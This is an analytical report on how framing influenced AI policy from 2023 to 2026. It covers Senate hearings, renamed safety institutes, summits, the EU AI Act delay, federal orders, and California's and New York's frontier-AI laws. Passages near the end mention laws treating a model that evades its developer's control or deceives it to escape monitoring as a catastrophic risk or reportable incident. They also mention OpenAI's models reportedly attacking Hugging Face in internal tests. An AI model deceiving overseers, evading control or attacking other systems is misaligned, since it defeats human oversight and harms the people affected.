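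The senators sometimes sounded more certain than the companies. Sam Altman told them that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and cancer, but said current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

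Leach argues that the industry shaped how senators understood AI and so narrowed the laws they would consider. If senators believe nobody can stop AI, they have little reason to discuss stopping it. This is a reasonable account of how a frame might work, but the hearings do not show that the senators learned these beliefs from the witnesses. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that the AI "genie" was already out of the bottle, and the Democratic senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have picked it up from that testimony.

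Leach selected representative quotations and did not measure how often each belief came up or compare these hearings with any others. A senator could also believe AI was inevitable and valuable and still want the government to decide who may build it. In September 2023, for example, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed licences for companies developing advanced general-purpose models.

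### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for a similar link between diagnosis and remedy on a much larger scale. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to find 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model then labelled each speech by whether it described a threat or an opportunity and what response it proposed. In almost 98 percent of the cases checked, the model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant.

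Job displacement and income insecurity made up 53 percent of the threats speakers described. Control of workers by algorithms came next, at about 20 percent. These figures come from an exploratory analysis that grouped short summaries of the speeches by topic, so they are less certain than the broad labels.

The remedies politicians proposed did not match these worries very well, and those who warned about lost income rarely proposed to replace it. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours, made up 2.3 percent of the responses proposed in all speeches about AI and work. Investment in AI and support for its adoption made up 55 percent, regulation 22 percent and training 21 percent. The largest topic within regulation was protection for copyright, creative work and the media.

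The remedies speakers favoured did vary with the broader frame of threat or opportunity. Those who described a threat mostly favoured regulation, and those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured investment. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described a threat, while conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in at least 80 percent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often.

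One would expect this if a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable, but also if parties start with a remedy and then choose a diagnosis to justify it. For example, a party that has always favoured business investment can easily find opportunities in AI. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs machines could take over are more likely to vote for the radical right. If parties took their diagnosis from their voters' situation, the radical right should have warned about AI, but it talked about AI much as the mainstream right did.

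Holding office may also affect which frame politicians use. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties talked more about opportunity and investment than opposition parties did, even after accounting for ideology and country. A government has to answer for economic growth, while the opposition can concentrate on what might go wrong. Chueri and Törnberg caution that they studied speeches rather than laws, and that they have not shown that entering office causes parties to change how they talk.

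### Attention, wording or votes

The strongest evidence is about what gets legislators' attention. Because Schiff and Schiff's experiment assigned emails to legislative offices at random, it shows that stories and expert information made offices more likely to look into AI. It is weaker evidence that frames matter, since the economic and ethical versions worked equally well.

Only one case, in Idaho, gives good evidence that a frame affected a bill's wording. Supporters there changed their argument and then dropped the requirement tied to the old one, though the bail industry and practical objections may have mattered as much. None of these studies shows that a frame changed votes, because whenever the argument changed between bills or drafts, what the bill required or who lobbied against it changed too.

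Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning frames to legislators. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment, not about AI, in which randomly chosen members of a state legislature received research on pending proposals. The research raised the number of cosponsors by 60 percent over the usual rate. For one bill that the research criticised, it reduced both cosponsorship and support in recorded votes. The experiment varied whether legislators had information, not how it was framed, but the same design would work for frames. Half of a legislature could receive a briefing that presents an AI bill as protection against catastrophe, and the other half a briefing that presents the same bill as a transparency measure. This experiment would have been easier to run in 2019, before AI companies had organised their lobbying and the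 parties had begun to take sides.

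## How governments took up and dropped the language of AI safety

Governments also promote their own frames through the names they give institutes, summits and orders. Between 2023 and 2026 the British and American governments adopted the word "safety" for the most serious risks of AI and then replaced it. A name is easy to change, so a new one is weak evidence of a new policy unless the institution's mandate, budget or staff changed as well.

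### Britain's crisis of 2023

The British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law, a position close to the incrementalist frame. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted a summit on the dangers of the most capable models and founded an institute to test them.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes this change to the power of ideas. The release of well-known generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about "existential threats". Cheung finds that the government shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The paper also suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct form of power.

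The timing is consistent with the warnings having influenced the British government. The letter calling for a pause appeared in March, the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, and Sunak announced the summit in June. But the warnings gained attention around the same time as ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate. MIRI had been giving similar warnings for two decades without any government founding an institute, so ChatGPT probably mattered a great deal. Without the warnings, though, ministers might have seen ChatGPT mainly as a business opportunity. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after it left the European Union, and a summit was a fairly easy way to get one.

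The shift also had limits, since the UK government kept relying on existing regulators and introduced no bill on advanced AI. It did spend money, starting with £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers told Parliament that the institute would "build public sector capability to conduct safety testing and research".

At the summit, 28 countries including the United States and China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase that Chambers focused on in a trade-press report on the event. Loss of control was now a subject of diplomacy, and the signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should prevent "misuse and issues of control". Despite the severity of this warning, they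 only encouraged developers to test their models and be open about their plans.

### From a safety summit to an impact summit

Three more summits followed, and none of them had "safety" in its name.

| Place and date | Official name | Did the US and Britain sign the main declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Both |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Both |
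| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Neither |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Both |

In Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reports that the American government wanted to avoid excessive regulation, and that many observers thought an administration opposed to diversity programmes was certain to refuse a declaration that mentioned inclusive AI and digital divides. Britain also refused to sign, but on nearly opposite grounds. A government spokesperson said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security.

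The Trump administration signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, although that text also stressed wider access to AI and made security and trust one of seven themes. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. If inclusive language had been the real obstacle in Paris, it should have been one in New Delhi too. Diplomacy may explain the difference better. India joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, during the summit, and the voluntary declaration required little of the United States.

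Some of the work that began at Bletchley continued after governments dropped the word "safety". The scientific report that the summit commissioned from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio still appears as the *International AI Safety Report*. The institutes also kept working together, although their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, took a new name without "safety" in December 2025.

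### Britain changes one word

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

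The mandate did change. When it launched in 2023, the institute was supposed to examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias to complete loss of human control. eWeek reported that under the new name it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The change is a loss for critics focused on present harms. In the announcement, Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". According to UKAuthority, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, responded that the government seemed to be moving from safety to national security. Both descriptions are partly right, because "safety" had covered present harms and catastrophe, and the government kept only the concern about catastrophe.

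Ministers also kept talking about loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote in a statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Spending Review in June 2025 set aside £240 million for the institute over several years, and in July the institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Hogarth stayed on as chair. On their own, the budget and the research programme do not suggest that Britain had given up on AI safety.

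Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn in 2025 that aligned Britain with new American priorities, while noting the institute's broad testing of chemical, biological and cyber risks. The timing suggests American influence, but evidence from before Trump's re-election counts against that as the main cause. In September 2024, AEI's *The UK’s AI Policy Pivot* (2024) already asked whether Britain was stepping back from leadership on AI safety, and attributed the change to the Labour government elected that July. Labour wanted growth, and its January 2025 AI plan was about data centres and adoption. The new American government may have made the change easier to announce without having caused it.

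A bigger institutional change came in July 2026, without a new name, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, put the former science minister Patrick Vallance in charge of an AI taskforce that reports directly to Downing Street. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, the taskforce is modelled on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and takes responsibility for the institute, which Verdantix still calls the AI Safety Institute. Bringing the institute closer to the prime minister probably matters more to its influence than whether its name includes "safety" or "security".

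### The American institute loses "safety"

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick also said, as quoted by CIO Dive, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

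Much of the work continued after the change. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay within the agency and act as industry's main government contact for testing. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre's new remit covered "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with "malign foreign influence" from rival countries' AI. The old institute's list had also included weapons and hacking. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024 and the centre about the same for 2026.

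The reference to foreign influence did lead to different work. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The word "demonstrable" may also matter, because it leaves room for testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen but gives less support for studying whether a system is hiding its goals, the danger that MIRI expects testing to miss.

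Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, said the renaming marked "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie's group wanted the testing to continue, so it had good reason to describe its continuation as settled.

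The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from outside scientists working with the institute, and had added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The institute's priorities therefore began to change months before its name did, and the new name reflected that change.

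Within a year the administration had also adopted a policy that resembled Biden's approach. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Checking powerful models before release is a risk-focused idea, but the administration adopted it in the language of cybersecurity, two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The jump in AI capabilities seems a more likely cause than any change of vocabulary, though talking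 about security may have made the policy easier to adopt for an administration that had mocked talk of safety.

### Europe: the argument and the standards

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before most of these events. The draft banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and applied lighter rules to the rest. The political scientist Onur Bakiner examined 302 responses to the draft in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law* (2023) and found competing visions of what AI is for and what the law should protect. Google asked for the law to favour privacy technologies, while more than a hundred civil society groups called for bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition in a joint statement in November 2021.

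Responses like these are good evidence that people were using several frames before the law existed, but they can't show which frame prevailed. Respondents to a consultation are self-selected, and a company that sends the Commission three pages may do its more important lobbying in meetings. The responses also date from 2021, before ChatGPT led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models.

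By 2024 competitiveness had become the dominant theme in Brussels. In a report that September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its digital rules burdened innovative firms. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, but a Commission spokesman ruled it out. In September Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, and in November the Commission proposed to delay them.

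These dates alone suggest that the competitiveness argument changed the Commission's mind, but there was also a practical reason. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties by following detailed technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished by their deadline. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. Even without concerns about competitiveness, the Commission might have hesitated to enforce rules that firms did not know how to follow. The American government was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules then.

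The text offers a partial test. The Commission's proposal tied the delay to the standards, so that the duties would start soon after the standards were ready, with a final date in case they were late. In the 2026 amendment, legislators removed that link and fixed the dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
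- High-risk AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

The delay will therefore last its full length even if the standards arrive early, which would be unnecessary if standards were the only concern. Legislators had another reason to set fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for. They also kept most of the high-risk duties and, after a scandal over sexual images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, banned AI that makes such images of people without their consent. The competitiveness argument thus accompanied a law that was delayed but only slightly weakened. Whether the difference between delaying and weakening the law matters will depend on whether companies ask for another delay in 2027.

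### "Woke AI" and a federal order

Partisan media may also carry frames into policy. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, analysed how Fox News had discussed AI risks since ChatGPT's release. Its coverage mostly attributed the danger to China or to left-wing ideologues, and treated individuals as responsible for protecting themselves. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare", a contemporary form of anti-communism, and argues that it limits which government responses look legitimate. A new regulator, for example, looks like part of the problem to someone who fears left-wing control of chatbots.

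Other right-leaning outlets shared Fox's concerns. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers outlets in six countries, found right-leaning ones warning that governments would use AI to "push a leftist agenda" or would "make AI woke".

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. One of its examples, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, clearly refers to Google's Gemini image generator, which caused an uproar in February 2024.

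The evidence that a frame shaped policy is stronger here than in most of the other cases. The requirement follows closely from the diagnosis, and it is hard to find another motive for it. AI companies had no obvious commercial reason to want a political test for their products, and no institutional deadline forced the government to act. The main alternative explanation is partisanship. Trump had been issuing orders against diversity programmes since his first day back in office, and this one extended the campaign to AI purchases.

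It is much less clear that Fox News was the route. Fox and the White House could both have been reacting to Gemini's images, or to each other. Direct evidence points to a different route. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, publicly credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke". Such an acknowledgment from an official is better evidence of influence than any number of broadcasts that came before an order. Hansen's study describes what Fox's coverage contained, but showing that the coverage influenced policy would require similar evidence, such as a draft or memo that cites the network.

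The order's practical reach was modest. It covers only what the government buys, and guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 lets suppliers meet much of it by providing documents that describe their models and rules of use.

### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 comes close to a pure test of whether words alone alter policy, because it changed the government's vocabulary but deliberately left the law as it was. It requires executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They must also "not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms (quoted in Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and growing abilities.

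The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term therefore covers even a program that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. The firm worries mainly about confusion, since federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

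So far the order has mostly affected web pages, and even those have only partly changed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the State Department calls Pax Silica its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence have "AI" in their names. The order sets no deadline for switching terms, so these pages do not violate it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the order by directing state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

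The new name does little to explain why policy changed that autumn. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments on the same day as the order, but under a separate agreement, and they could have signed the same text with "artificial intelligence" in place of the new name. The alarm over escaped models had also begun weeks earlier.

The name might matter more if it were written into law. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If Congress defined superintelligence as all AI, Senator Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, even spam filters, and its supporters would have to keep explaining that they meant something else. The legal obstacle would be small, because a bill can define its own terms, but campaigners would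 lose the plainest word for what they fear.

The word could also encourage caution. Trump himself said in December that the technology was "super" but might sometimes be "too super", and that some care was needed. Congress may not go along, however. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that were close to superintelligence or had reached it. People who want a ban already use the word in roughly this way.

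## How state bills on advanced AI were rewritten until they passed

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most capable AI models from causing a catastrophe. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, about the same kind of model. The first bill was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and the second the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The shift in emphasis from catastrophe to transparency may have helped the bills become law, but legislators also dropped many of their requirements. Comparing the successive drafts helps to show which change mattered more to the governors.

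### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Critical harm also included comparable damage by an AI acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

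Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and undergo an outside compliance audit every year. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to identify their customers, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds.

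The attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

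This was a risk-focused remedy, because it placed limits on developers before they trained or released a model. It was also much milder than the pause thousands of people had called for a year earlier.

### Who supported SB 1047 and who opposed it

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, counted ten major revisions to the bill and found opinion roughly split within each of the usual interest groups, including large companies, leading researchers and politicians of both parties. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would turn companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. His supporters included:

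- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, which warned that catastrophic threats could appear quickly. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".
- Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, which described the veto as a forfeited opportunity.
- Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Wiener's office cited both in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024).

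Anthropic was more guarded. It had argued against prescriptive rules, but after late amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The opponents mostly talked about innovation and national leadership:

- OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to Wiener "OPPOSE". It wanted federal rules and not a "patchwork of state laws", in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*.
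- Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment in AI and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it, citing two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. If OpenAI objected to any state regulation of advanced AI, a later bill with lighter duties would not have resolved its objection.

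Despite the opposition, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began with the economy, noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would burden large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

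But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks".

Newsom's veto message is mainly incrementalist. He wanted rules that followed the evidence and depended on how people used AI. He also raised an accelerationist worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that helps the public, and made the risk-focused admission that the state should act before a disaster. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that Newsom's approach would let companies develop systems unsafely and would then restrict what people did with them, with no way to enforce the restrictions.

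On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener could then try again with a bill that cited the governor's own advisers.

### From preventing catastrophe to producing evidence

The experts, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They treated a lack of reliable information as a problem in its own right. Developers knew far more than the government or the public about what their models could do and how well their safeguards worked. If the state made developers share more of this information, it could base later rules on better evidence.

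People can accept this argument whether they expect the tests to find little danger or a lot, so it fits both the incrementalist and the risk-focused frames.

Wiener's new bill adopted the argument openly. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), credits the working group with "sound principles" and calls for "a robust and transparent evidence environment". Several of the group's recommendations became requirements:

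- Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.
- Developers may not punish employees who work on serious risks for reporting a danger to the authorities.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 follows the experts less closely on outside evaluation, which they had recommended along with legal protection for independent researchers who test models. The law only requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that it also lacks the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals.

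The order of events suggests that the report affected the bill's substance. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports among the changes the Assembly had made by 5 September. So SB 53 became stricter after the report, although it remained much weaker than SB 1047.

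Wiener changed the remedy in SB 53 but still justified the bill by the risk of catastrophe. Its findings list "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk, and that phrase does not appear in the findings of SB 1047. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count as a critical safety incident.

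### New York's three versions

The first text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), appeared in March 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and protected whistleblowers, but it had no shutdown requirement. A company about to become a large developer would have needed a safety protocol before it started training. Penalties could reach 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power for its most advanced models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation.

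By June legislators had removed the audits, the whistleblower section and the duty that applied before training. The text that the New York State Senate passed replaced the percentage-based penalties with fixed penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million. That lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing power. Legislators also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else used its model to cause harm. But they kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and added a requirement to test whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*.

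New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the state's frontier AI bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed changes as a complete rewrite. Legislators first rejected the changes, then won back some of their requirements. Hochul signed the version passed in June on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

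The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed the June text and replaced it with one closely based on SB 53, much of it copied word for word. The findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits, a more obvious priority for California than for New York. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases. Its findings leave out California's examples of catastrophic risk, including loss of control, although the bill's definition of such risk still covers a model that evades control.

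New York's legislators did get a few terms stricter than those in California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers will pay its costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

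| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, with over $100 million in total computing costs | As in SB 53 |
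| Main duties | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework | Safety protocol and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a disclosure statement |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages | Attorney general can seek penalties, not damages | Penalties and court orders; no new right for private parties to sue | Penalties; no new right for private parties to sue |
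| Shutdown requirement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report; incidents within 72 hours | Framework and model reports; incidents within 15 days | Safety protocol; incidents within 72 hours | Framework and model reports; incidents within 72 hours |
| Main penalties, up to | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
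| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025 on condition of amendment | Signed March 2026; in force from January 2027 |

### Did the new argument get the bills signed?

The transparency argument seems to have won few extra votes in California's legislature. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so the question is why he signed SB 53.

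Newsom's stated objection does not explain well why he vetoed the earlier bill but signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also applies whether people use a model for risky or basic tasks. If he had mainly worried about missing small, dangerous models, he would have had as much reason to veto SB 53. More likely, he could accept a law aimed at the largest developers once it required much less of them.

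New York provides a better test because the label changed less than the duties. In the March and June texts, the section containing the ban on risky releases was already headed "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use". Even so, Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators promised to rewrite the duties. This suggests that weaker duties mattered more than the label, although the heading doesn't show how supporters described the bill in public, and they may have talked mostly about catastrophe.

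Changes in companies' positions are harder to separate from changes in the bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a firmer position than it had taken on SB 1047. But large developers had little to lose from the new bill, whose findings note that they already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They may have supported it because its duties were lighter. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the late changes in New York to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

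Signing a modest law also let both governors claim leadership on AI safety without driving away an industry their state wanted to keep. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026, wrote when she signed the RAISE Act that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and that the federal government did not, Route Fifty reported.

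The threat of federal preemption may have given governors both a reason to avoid strict laws that might provoke Congress and a reason to act before Washington stopped them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed shortly after President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state AI laws. Copying California also partly answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, though Pozza and colleagues still call the RAISE Act "another unique state standard". The threat of preemption may explain why New York's law looks so much like California's, but it cannot explain the 2024 veto, which came before Trump returned to office.

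The transparency argument probably had more influence on which requirements survived than on whether the governors would sign. As with Idaho's HB 118, supporters lost the requirement that developers meet a standard but kept the requirement that they disclose information. Newsom's experts gave both sides a respectable reason to settle on disclosure, and SB 53 gained its reporting duties after the experts had argued for them. Without that argument, Newsom might have signed a law that covered only whistleblowers, or no law at all.

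### What supporters gave up

Supporters lost the parts of SB 1047 that mattered most to the risk-focused aim of setting limits before training or release: the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the independent audits. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings, where it creates no duty. A developer must follow its own safety framework, but the developer decides how much risk that framework allows.

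The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company might rationally pay that to avoid delaying an important model, although it would also have to consider its reputation.

Less obviously, the rewrites also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The enacted laws mostly cover only incidents in which someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The older wording would probably have required a report when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging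 Face during internal tests in 2026. Under SB 53, whether a report was required would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and what the tests were designed to do.

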